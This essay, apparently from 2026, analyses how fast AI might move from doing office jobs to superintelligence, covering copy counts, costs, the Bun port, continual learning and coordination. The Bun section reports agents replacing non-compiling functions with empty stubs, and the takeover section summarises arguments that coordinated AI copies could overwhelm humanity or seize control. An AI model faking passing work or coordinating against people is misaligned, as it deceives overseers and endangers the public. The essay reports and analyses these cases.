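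Even a perfect score wouldn't show that Astra could do a mathematician's job, because the conjectures test whether a model can solve problems but not whether it can find them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas should state is often much harder than proving them. If models are much worse at choosing questions than at answering them, choosing questions could be their weakest skill in this job. Even so, mathematicians have quickly started using AI. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new preprints that acknowledge AI rises from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credit it with a substantial contribution to the research.

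Astra's results are more mixed outside mathematics. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, it scores a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Like the GDPval-AA ratings, the index compares models only with each other, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when Astra doesn't have the right answer to a factual question, it gives a wrong one 51% of the time instead of declining to answer. That is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%, but few firms would keep an accountant who made up an answer half the time he didn't know one, even if he were excellent at number theory. Astra also did better than its predecessor on simulated office projects that span several weeks and thousands of files, but it presented its work less well.

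OpenAI has since trained a newer model to make clearer and better-designed slides, spreadsheets and documents, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If this worked as well as OpenAI says, it is a small example of a weak skill that improved quickly once a developer paid attention to it. It corresponds to the row in the table above with the shortest wait and the least superhuman worker. Memory and learning on the job may be much harder to fix than slides, though.

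### Floors and averages

In the minimum formula, one skill can't make up for another, but in practice it often does. In the 1970s, mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem by reducing it to a very large number of cases and having a computer check them all. An AI that reads very fast can make up for a poor memory by rereading the whole project file every morning. An AI can also make up for low reliability by trying again, if checking the results takes little effort. Astra settled two of the Erdős conjectures in only one attempt out of three, which is fine when Lean rejects the bad proofs.

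Suppose that success in the two-skill job depends on the geometric mean of the skills instead of the minimum. The AI starts at √(8 × 0.5) = 2 hours and needs only two doublings to reach 8 hours, so it can do the job after 8 months instead of 16. By then its strong skill is at 32 hours and its weak one is at 2. So if strong skills can compensate for weak ones, the AI reaches the worker threshold sooner and is less superhuman when it does.

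Real jobs are probably a mixture. Many skills have a floor, below which no strength elsewhere helps. A payroll manager who sometimes invents tax codes is unsuitable, however fast they work. Above the floor, strengths add up. The argument that the thresholds merge depends on this mixture. If an AI's weakest skill fully determined how well it did the job, then an AI whose weakest skill had just reached the bar would be a barely adequate worker, and its 128-hour skill would add nothing. The weakest skill can delay the worker's arrival without limiting how good the worker is only if the bar is just a floor.

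The strong skills may also stop improving, or further improvement may stop mattering. Once a payslip is correct, for example, more skill can't make it better. If the strong skill levelled off at 32 hours, the weak one would still take 16 months to reach the bar, but the strong one would then be at four times the bar instead of 16 times. A skill levelling off is different from a test running out of room. A model that scores 98% on Tier 4 can hardly raise its score, but it still had plenty of room to improve at mathematics, as the Erdős conjectures showed.

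### Superintelligence has a weakest skill too

The standard definition of superintelligence requires superhuman ability at virtually all skills, not just many, so weak skills delay superintelligence as well. Suppose, arbitrarily, that a superintelligence needs every skill to reach 1,024 hours, or 128 times the 8 hours the job requires. If both skills start at 8 hours and double every four months, the AI can do the job today and is superintelligent after seven doublings, or 28 months. If the weak skill starts at 30 minutes instead, the AI can do the job after 16 months and is superintelligent after 44. The weak skill delays both thresholds by 16 months, so the gap between them is still 28 months.

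But "virtually all" allows some exceptions. Suppose the job needs ten skills, nine starting at 8 hours and one at 30 minutes, and superintelligence requires only nine of the ten to reach 1,024 hours. The AI can do the job after 16 months and is superintelligent after 28, so the interval shrinks to 12 months. If the weak skill starts at just under four minutes, the AI crosses both thresholds on the same day, and if it starts lower, the AI becomes superintelligent before it can do the job.

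Whether such an exception is plausible depends on the skill. An AI that couldn't draw might still be superintelligent by almost anyone's standard. But the weaknesses that keep AI out of most white-collar jobs are presumably more general, like forgetting what happened last month. An AI with that problem would also be a worse lawyer, doctor and engineer, so it's not clear that it could far exceed the best humans in virtually all domains. Counting a general weakness as one exception out of ten doesn't seem to resolve this difficulty.

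The economist Noah Smith uses a much looser standard for superintelligence. In his March 2026 Noahpinion essay, *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he argues that current AI combines roughly human-level language and pattern recognition with the speed and memory that computers have always had. It can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, which no human can. He grants that people are still better at some things, but says that animals are also better than people at some things. Chimps have better working memory and his rabbit has better hearing, he says, yet nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent.

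In Smith's view, superintelligence came before the worker threshold, and he accepts that AI might never take all human jobs. But he also bets that AI could take control of the Earth if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of its own production chain. A drop-in worker also needs autonomy and memory. So the skills AI is weak at still matter a great deal to his argument, and he and his critics may mostly disagree about whether to call AI superintelligent before or after it gains them.

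Smith also raises the possibility that some skills have a ceiling near the human level. Smith says that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that on where to get lunch Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person. If nobody can be much better than thoughtful humans at taste, judgement and intuition, an AI could cross the worker threshold and never meet the strict definition of superintelligence. Smith claims only a "nonzero chance" of this. The lunch example favours his argument, because even an excellent choice of lunch gains little. Judgement about which scientific questions to pursue may have much more room above the best humans.

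### One ability or many

How long the weak skills take to develop also depends on whether progress in the strong ones carries over to them. The economist Robin Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he first encountered this debate in 1984. Intelligence may consist of a few general abilities, in which case an AI that was superintelligent in a few key areas could easily learn almost everything else. Or it may consist of a great many separate skills, each of which has to be developed separately.

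Hanson thinks different abilities probably depend on separate skills. People who are good at mathematics do tend to learn other hard subjects well, but he attributes this mostly to better brain hardware rather than to a few general tricks. He also notes that AI's fast progress in mathematics and coding is commonly explained by how easy results there are to verify. Even if AI raced ahead in both fields, he expects it would take decades to spread through most of the economy.

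If Hanson is right, the slow row of the table is too optimistic, since a neglected skill might not improve until somebody worked on it. AI would become extremely good at mathematics long before it could do most office jobs. The interval after the worker threshold could also be long, because each remaining skill would need separate work to get from adequate to far beyond human level. If he is wrong and abilities are general, the weak skills should improve along with the strong ones, and both thresholds should come sooner.

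Both views predict Astra's gains on long office projects, because OpenAI trains its models for professional work as well as mathematics, so these gains don't count against Hanson. A better test would be a model that its developer had further trained only in mathematics. If it also became better at remembering what colleagues had told it, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's position.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues for giving up generality as a goal and says that humans aren't general either. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is bad at chess compared with a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues think we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this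 confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They also argue that specialists will beat generalists, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every possible problem. For example, they think the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. The theorem is weak support for this, because office jobs are a small and closely related part of all possible problems, and they accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. An employer would hardly care whether one model or ten specialists did the payroll, but the ten would have to pass work to each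 other without losing anything, which adds another skill to the minimum needed to replace a worker.

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a proposed goal for AI, is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. The proposed measure is how fast it acquires new skills. This changes the weakest-skill argument, because employers judge workers by the level they reach after a normal period of training. They don't reject a payroll manager for not knowing the new software if she can learn it in a month. If an AI could learn any missing skill in two weeks, its weakest skill would delay it only that long. If it then exceeded people at whatever it learned, as the definition requires, there would be almost no interval between the worker threshold and superintelligence. An AI that learned as quickly as a new employee but stopped improving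 at an employee's standard would cross only the worker threshold.

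## What copying, speed and falling prices add

Training an accountant takes years, and a firm that needs a second one has to find another person with that training. Once a developer has trained an AI that can do the job, adding a second one takes only the computing power to run it. This is another reason to expect the worker threshold and superintelligence to arrive together. Even if no copy were smarter than an ordinary professional, the first human-level AI worker would soon be followed by millions of copies, which would not need sleep and might work faster than people.

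Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power:

- *Input and output speed.* Current models can take in several books in seconds.
- *Processing speed.* More computing power lets an AI think faster, or think about more things in parallel.
- *Memory.* An AI can hold far more in its working memory than a person can, and can memorise large parts of the internet.
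- *Substrate independence.* An AI can move to a different computer, for example a faster one.
- *Lossless replication.* Its owner can copy it exactly, including whatever it has learned, and start or pause the copies as needed.
- *Shared experience.* Copies can pass on what they have learned directly.

Digital machines may have some disadvantages too. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. Genewein and colleagues also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit may not learn to form them.

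Speed helps much more with some jobs than with others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world or other software may slow it down. If the payroll manager spent half of her six weeks waiting for the tax office, IT and the first payday, even an infinitely fast replacement would need three weeks.

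### Winning by numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI with only human-level skills could overwhelm humanity if it coordinated against us. He assumed that such an AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. He expected the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and perhaps reach billions. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he considered tens or hundreds of billions of copies, enough to do most of the world's thinking.

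*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a takeover is plausible but doubts that such large numbers of copies are critical to it. If that is right, the copies' abilities matter more than their number. Karnofsky's figure for the running cost was also a guess, based on the human brain and made before any model could do much office work.

### Counting the copies

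It is now possible to start from actual models. A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Producing one takes roughly two operations for each active parameter, meaning each of the model's internal numbers that it uses for that token. So

copies = C / (2 · P · r),

where C is the usable computing power in operations per second, P is the number of active parameters and r is the number of tokens each copy writes per second.

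Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it can use 30% of that capacity, so C is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the model has 10¹¹ active parameters and writes 50 tokens a second, each copy needs 10¹³ operations a second, and the company can run 3 million copies. It could also try to run 300,000 copies at ten times the speed, although chips usually work less efficiently that way.

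The 30% is optimistic. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) assumes between 5% and 30%, and at 5% OpenAI could run only 500,000 copies.

Memory can also limit how many copies a chip runs before arithmetic speed does. Each copy needs its own record of the text it is working with, and the chip has to read that record again for every new token. Three million copies on 100,000 chips is 30 per chip. If each record took up 5 gigabytes, the 30 records would need 150 gigabytes, but Nvidia's H100, a chip of about the assumed speed, has 80. Office work makes these records long because the AI has to read so much before it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models requests with 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens of output, but the formula counts only the output.

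The hardest number to estimate is how many tokens a piece of work takes. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes it as poorly measured. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, a copy writes 180,000 tokens an hour, so it would do between 11 and 108 minutes of human work in that time. It can also work 168 hours a week instead of 40. The 3 million copies would therefore do the work of 2.3 million to 23 million full-time employees, on tasks the model can do.

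Published counts vary even more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing about 19 trillion tokens a day by the 240,000 that a person might think in a working day gives 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives about 100,000.

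Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimated that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2024 could have done the work of 8 million people, compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world's compute could support 6.8 million digital workers in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI alone some months earlier.

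In *Counting AGIs*, Stewart Hunter and Taylor (2024) estimated that the developer of the first AGI could run anywhere from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of it. Most of their methods gave estimates towards the higher end. They also collected earlier estimates, including one by the researcher Tom Davidson.

| Estimate by | What is running, and where | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
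| Davidson | GPT-4, on the computing power that trained it | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5, on OpenAI's chips in 2025 | 7 million |
| Milkweed | Current models, on the world's chips at the end of 2024 | 8 million |
| 01.me | Current models, on the world's chips in early 2026 | 6.8 million |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI, on its developer's chips | Perhaps 100 million |
| Karnofsky | AGI in 2036, on the computing power that trained it | Several hundred million |
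| Stewart Hunter and Taylor | The first AGI, on its developer's chips | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions |

*Counting AGIs* includes a correction for how much a model achieves with each token. If it needs a thousand tokens where a person would need one, the number of workers falls by a factor of a thousand, which in the example above would leave 3,000 workers instead of 3 million. (The printed formula inverts this correction, so a worse model gives more workers, but the explanation is clear enough.)

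Readers of the post also disagreed about whose chips to count. One argued that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid everyone else for cloud computing, so its AI would soon run on most of the world's chips. Another replied that customers need time to switch and that cloud providers have existing contracts. Both could be right. The number of copies would then start at what the company's own chips can support and rise as the company signs new contracts.

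The number of copies should also rise as hardware improves. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If growth continued at 4.6-fold a year, 3 million copies of a fixed model would become about 63 million in two years. But developers release larger models too, and Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI may need much more computing power.

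### What the work costs

The first AI workers might cost more than people, in which case nobody will run millions of them. In its most expensive mode, OpenAI's o3 model cost far more than a person would on the ARC test of visual puzzles, at about $2,000 to $3,000 per puzzle according to the blog Strange Loop Canon.

Such prices have tended to fall quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Emberson and Roodman found a 13-fold fall a year since 2023 on five benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues use a more conservative 4-fold fall a year for the underlying cost of computing.

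Suppose the first AI that can hold an office job costs $500 for each hour of human work it does, and a person costs $75. If the AI's price fell 13-fold a year, it would match the person's after about nine months. If it fell 4-fold a year, that would take about 16 months. Until then, AI would be able to do the job, but employers would have little reason to run many copies of it. So high prices could separate the worker threshold from superintelligence, though perhaps not for long.

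These trends describe how fast an existing ability gets cheaper, not how much the newest ability costs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks required more expensive models. The price per token can also be misleading. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, which handles business spending, showing that American firms paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. But frontier models' share of usage also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% in September, so some of the decline probably came from firms choosing cheaper models.

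An employer cares more about the price of a finished task. If a person checks every attempt and the AI tries again after each failure, the expected cost is

(k · p + v) / s,

where k is the number of tokens per attempt in millions, p is the price per million, v is the cost of checking an attempt and s is the chance of success. Suppose an attempt takes 2 million tokens at $10 per million, checking costs $30, and half of the attempts succeed. A finished task then costs $100. If tokens became ten times cheaper, it would still cost $64. Raising the success rate to 90% would save more, bringing the cost down to about $56 at the old token price.

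There is much less published evidence on the price of finished tasks than on the price of tokens. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer, but that estimate leaves out failed attempts and checking. Each of GPT-6 Astra's Erdős solutions cost about $44,000, including failed attempts, but it is hard to say what a mathematician would have charged.

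### The port of Bun

The translation of Bun in May 2026 is a rare case of a whole project with detailed figures. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that AI agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, and that he was the only engineer supervising them.

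He first spent about three hours with the model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Then he tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another made the corrections.

The project cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 6,000 hours, so the agents cost $27.50 for each hour of human work they replaced. If engineers cost $50 to $100 an hour, the agents were about two to four times cheaper, before counting Sumner's own time. The time saving was much larger, because the project took 11 days instead of the estimated year, or about 33 times less.

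If all 64 agents ran for the full 11 days, each worked at about a third of an engineer's pace, since together they spent nearly 17,000 hours on work that Sumner thinks would have taken people 6,000. They finished quickly because there were 64 of them and they worked day and night. They also read about 113 tokens for each one they wrote, mostly text that the system had already processed and could reuse cheaply. Counting only the tokens they wrote would leave out nearly all the tokens they processed.

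Translating a program is close to the ideal job for many copies of an AI. The old program determined exactly what the new one should do, the work was already divided into files, and a test suite with over a million checks could run on both versions. Few office projects have these advantages, and the payroll manager, for example, had a trial run but no comparable set of tests.

Even so, the agents sometimes undid each other's work, and at one point, when some functions wouldn't compile, they replaced them with empty ones. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when this happened. The case shows that one expert who knows a program well can direct a very large amount of routine work on it. But the agents needed much more supervision than three experienced engineers would have, so it isn't evidence that they were drop-in workers.

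Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, and nobody outside has checked his cost figures or his guess about the three engineers. The port does seem to be in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun. Sumner says his team would never have done the port by hand, so it didn't directly replace three engineers.

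### What three million workers can do together

Sumner's agents could each take different files, but on a single hard problem, many of them would have tried the same things. A simple way to model this is to assume that N workers produce as much as N^a workers who never duplicate each other's efforts. With a = 0.5, 3 million copies produce as much as about 1,700 such workers. The 0.5 is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. With a = 0.7 the figure is 34,000, and with a = 0.3 it is only about 90. If the copies run payrolls for separate firms, a should be close to 1.

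Human teams also duplicate effort, so the same rule applies to them. With a = 0.5, a field of 10,000 researchers is equivalent to only 100 workers, and 3 million copies, each as good as one of those researchers, would progress 17 times as fast as the field. At the low end, the superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe has to outperform 10,000 experts at ten times their speed, so a fleet of expert-level copies might qualify as soon as it started running. Against 50,000 experts, it would be less than eight times as fast and would fall short. These comparisons assume that each copy matches an expert, but the worker threshold requires only the ability of an ordinary professional.

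Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If a single reviewer misses 20% of the errors in a document, five reviewers whose misses are independent would together miss only about 0.03%. But if every copy of a model were unable to see the same 10% of the errors, any number of copies would miss at least that 10%. In the Bun port, reviewing agents caught many bugs that other copies had written, so their errors weren't all shared. However, 19 known faults got through, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. An author and a reviewer with the same blind spot would be expected to miss this kind of mistake, although human programmers might have missed it too.

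More copies help with a rare idea only if the model is capable of having it. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of finding the idea, 3 million copies have a 95% chance that at least one finds it within a year. Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures seem partly to reflect this limit, since it settled a few and repeatedly failed at most of the others. A firm that hired 3 million human accountants would also get a few remarkable people by chance, which it would not get by copying a median accountant 3 million times.

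## Shared learning and coordination among AI workers

Copying an AI worker 3 million times doesn't by itself give the copies new abilities, but shared learning and better coordination might. If AI workers learned on the job, they could pool what they learned, and each copy might soon know more than any person in its profession. If they worked together better than people do, they could form organisations that outperform any human one, even if no member was exceptional.

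### Pooling experience

The argument about pooling comes from Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Aschenbrenner. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show. He rated them "5/10" at simple jobs like finding clips in a transcript, and they didn't get better. A model would start to grasp his style after he rewrote a few paragraphs for it, then lose that understanding when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

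What the models lack is *continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Patel thinks AI can't replace most white-collar workers without it. In June 2025 he would have taken an even bet that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. He expects a great deal to follow:

1. Employers deploy copies of the AI throughout the economy, and each copy learns its own job.
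2. The copies merge what they have learned, which people can't do.
3. One system thereby learns every job in the world.
4. That system might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even if nobody improves its algorithms any further.

If this is right, the ability that finally gets AI across the worker threshold also carries it well beyond, and the interval is short.

If N copies each do h hours of human work a day, and a working year is 2,000 hours, together they gain N · h / 2,000 working years of experience a day. For 3 million copies each doing 24 hours of human work a day, that is 36,000 years. Spread evenly over 1,000 occupations, it is 36 years, or nearly a whole career, in each occupation every day.

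The AI fleet's combined experience only matters if the copies can merge what they learn. The world's billion or so human knowledge workers gain about 2.7 million working years of experience a day, roughly 75 times as much as the fleet, but most of what they learn stays in their own heads. If a developer could copy its most experienced AI worker but not merge what the copies learn, the whole fleet would learn only at that one worker's pace, about 4.4 working years per calendar year.

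Pooled experience would be most useful for rare problems. If a problem comes up once in 1,000 working years, a person with a 40-year career has a 4% chance of seeing it. The fleet would see it about once a month. But workers learn little on most days. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggested the gains might follow a power law. For example, if knowledge grew with the 0.3 power of experience, a thousand times more experience would bring only about eight times more knowledge.

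### Obstacles to merging

The 36 years of experience would also be unusual, because they would consist of one day from each of 3,000 copies. Pooling gives the copies more lessons, but it doesn't shorten the wait for results that take weeks. The payroll manager, for example, found out only on the first payday whether her six-week project had worked. If 3,000 copies each started such a project on the same morning, none of them would know for weeks how any of the projects turned out.

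Many of the lessons are also confidential. An AI that runs a firm's payroll learns its employees' salaries and overtime arrangements, which the firm won't want a competitor's copy of the AI to know. In his case for continual learning, Patel argues that people underrate how many skills are specific to one company, but those skills would be the least useful to share with other companies.

Suppose that only a tenth of the lessons are general and only a fifth of employers let the developer use them. The fleet would then gain 720 working years of experience a day instead of 36,000. Spread across 1,000 occupations, that would still add up to a 40-year career in each within eight weeks. So confidentiality would keep the lessons from being merged only if nearly all employers refused.

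Developers could also keep what an AI learns from each customer with that customer. Engram, a start-up whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights would then hold the kind of knowledge about the company that an employee builds up over several years. If every customer had its own weights, such a product could bring AI to the worker threshold without pooling what it learns across customers.

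Training a model on a new job also tends to make it worse at earlier ones, because it uses the same weights for everything it knows. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can retrain the model from scratch on the old and new data together, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* points out that this is very expensive and becoming more so. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has an interest in this being true, because he co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. Even with a cure, some lessons would contradict each other. If one firm pays double on Saturdays and another doesn't, the merged model has to learn which rule applies where.

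Patel relays a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge for how merging might work. Fairly specialised agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches. The central model would have to learn from other agents' experience, but a record of what an agent did doesn't always show why it worked. Patel's saxophone students have the same difficulty with their notes, although a model could train on thousands of complete recordings, which contain far more.

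Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's first essay that reinforcement learning could in principle work much like human learning on the job. He thinks current AI is worse than people at reliably judging its own work and at learning a lot from each example. Learning less from each example could undo much of the benefit of a large fleet. If an AI needed 1,000 examples where a person needs one, it would take about 83 years to learn to handle a problem that comes up once a month.

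Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected AI companies to be doing training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, using about as much computation as a brain, would therefore be vastly superhuman almost immediately. But if efficient learning needs far more computation than a brain uses, the step from AI worker to superintelligence could be slow even with continual learning.

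Suppose the merger works anyway, and one AI has a career's worth of experience in every occupation. Its expertise would be broader than any person's, which Genewein and colleagues would "arguably" count as a form of superintelligence. It is less clear whether it would also be better than the best specialists. To surpass people through practice, it would have to recognise work better than theirs. It could often check a program by running a test, but to judge its consulting advice it would depend on a human client's opinion.

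An AI that learned many jobs might become better at each one if lessons from one job helped with others. Hanson doubts that this happens much. He writes on Overcoming Bias that a nation would not get rich by training its people mainly in mathematics, because that training seems to help too little in other professions. If the same is true of most jobs, an AI that had learned 1,000 occupations would resemble 1,000 experienced professionals who communicate perfectly. It would be extremely useful, but it might not outperform the best person in any of those occupations.

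### Working without continual learning

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Patel has given up on current methods too early. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he asks what would happen if the next saxophone student could read hundreds of thousands of words of notes, look up far more, write new tools and start again from the same mental state as often as necessary. He says that if a few paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save good examples and supply them at the start of each session. When a model undoes an earlier improvement because it has forgotten the reason for it, he thinks the obvious fix is to write the reason in the code, as human programmers do.

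Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison with employees is unfair, because employers invest so much in people. He considers one hour of learning for every two of work a reasonable estimate. A firm that spent years and a lot of money adapting an AI to a job might get a much better worker than Patel got in a hundred hours. He would bet against Patel's date of 2032 because he expects AI to learn on the job sooner, though probably not in the way humans do.

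Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He thinks present systems are already AGI. He expects somebody to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks this will produce a new type of AI rather than a better version of today's language models.

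The notes and tools Mowshowitz describes would make it easier for AI to replace white-collar workers, but they would also weaken Patel's argument about what comes next. Suppose an AI does payroll well because it rereads a long file about the firm every morning. Copies can share such files instantly, without catastrophic forgetting. But each copy can use only what fits into its context, so it would resemble an ordinary worker with access to an excellent library. No single system would have learned every job, and superintelligence could arrive long after AI workers do.

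### Continual learning in 2026

Opinions still differed widely in 2026. According to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, Demis Hassabis said in January that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning, better memory or longer context windows. In May, Andrew Lampinen described a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI is furthest behind people. He argued in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers had concentrated on the wrong problems.

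*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more optimistic. Models have two superhuman memories, one in their weights and one in their context, but nothing transfers information from the context to the weights. The post argues that recent research may be closer to connecting the two than most people assume. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Patel in 2025 that he put the odds of a solution by the end of 2028 at 50%, because he expected automated AI research to speed up the work.

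These are mostly opinions and plans. There is much less public evidence of how well any deployed model learns a job over several months, and such evidence would be harder to collect than ordinary test scores. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many current evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change. If a model learned from 3 million jobs at once, test results from March might be of little use for judging the same model in June.

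Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually. In December 2025 he predicted that AI companies would release something they called continual learning within a year, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He also doubts that the first company to make progress will pull far ahead, since its competitors will see roughly how the feature works and copy it.

A gradual arrival makes a sudden jump less likely, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the time between AI that can replace white-collar workers and superintelligence. If weak learners have already pooled their lessons for several years, the first system that can replace these workers will start with all of that experience, and much of the pooling would already have happened.

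### Competence and coordination

The other mechanism depends on how well the copies work together. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model an economy in which people and AI agents form firms. The paper gives the mathematics behind their essay *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, also known as *The Economics of Intelligence*. Both come from Google DeepMind, and Legg also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*.

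The economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. A bigger firm can divide its work more finely, but its workers have limited attention, lose information each time they hand work over, and have their own career interests. Imas and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's *competence* (how good it is at particular tasks) from its *coordination* (how well it works with others).

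Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence L is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, a and b:

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A firm of only coders or only writers has a competence of just 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this *mosaic intelligence*, because the team has a combination of skills that none of its members has. According to Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026), they also tested 100 people in six fields and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Identical copies of an AI can't complement each other in this way.

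A firm with m workers and an average coordination of y then produces, per worker,

L · e^(1.75m/(1+m)) · (1+m)^(y−1).

The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. If y is below 1, the last factor shrinks with each added worker, and output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1−y) − 1 workers. Coders and writers score 0.75 on coordination, so their output per worker is highest in a firm of six. The coordinators score 0.97 but are bad at both coding and writing. A coordinator working alone would produce about 2.3 units, but adding her to a mixed firm of six raises its output by about 8 units.

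Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in small and large firms, so it doesn't change the best size. Only coordination does. If y is above 1, there is no best size, because each additional worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call AI of this kind *supercooperative*. They distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Task skills | Coordination | Best size of an all-AI firm |
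|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best human at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 | About 7 copies in the example |
| Supercompetent AI | Above every human at every task | At most 1 | About 7 copies in the example |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human at every task | Above 1 | Unlimited |
| ASI | Above every human at every task | Above every human, and above 1 | Unlimited |

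This standard for ASI is much easier to meet than the standard of 100,000 expert-years in *From AGI to ASI*. An AI that scored 9.1 at both tasks and 1.01 at coordination would qualify. In the model, human specialists still work in small markets when AI is right at this threshold. Imas and colleagues stress that such results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

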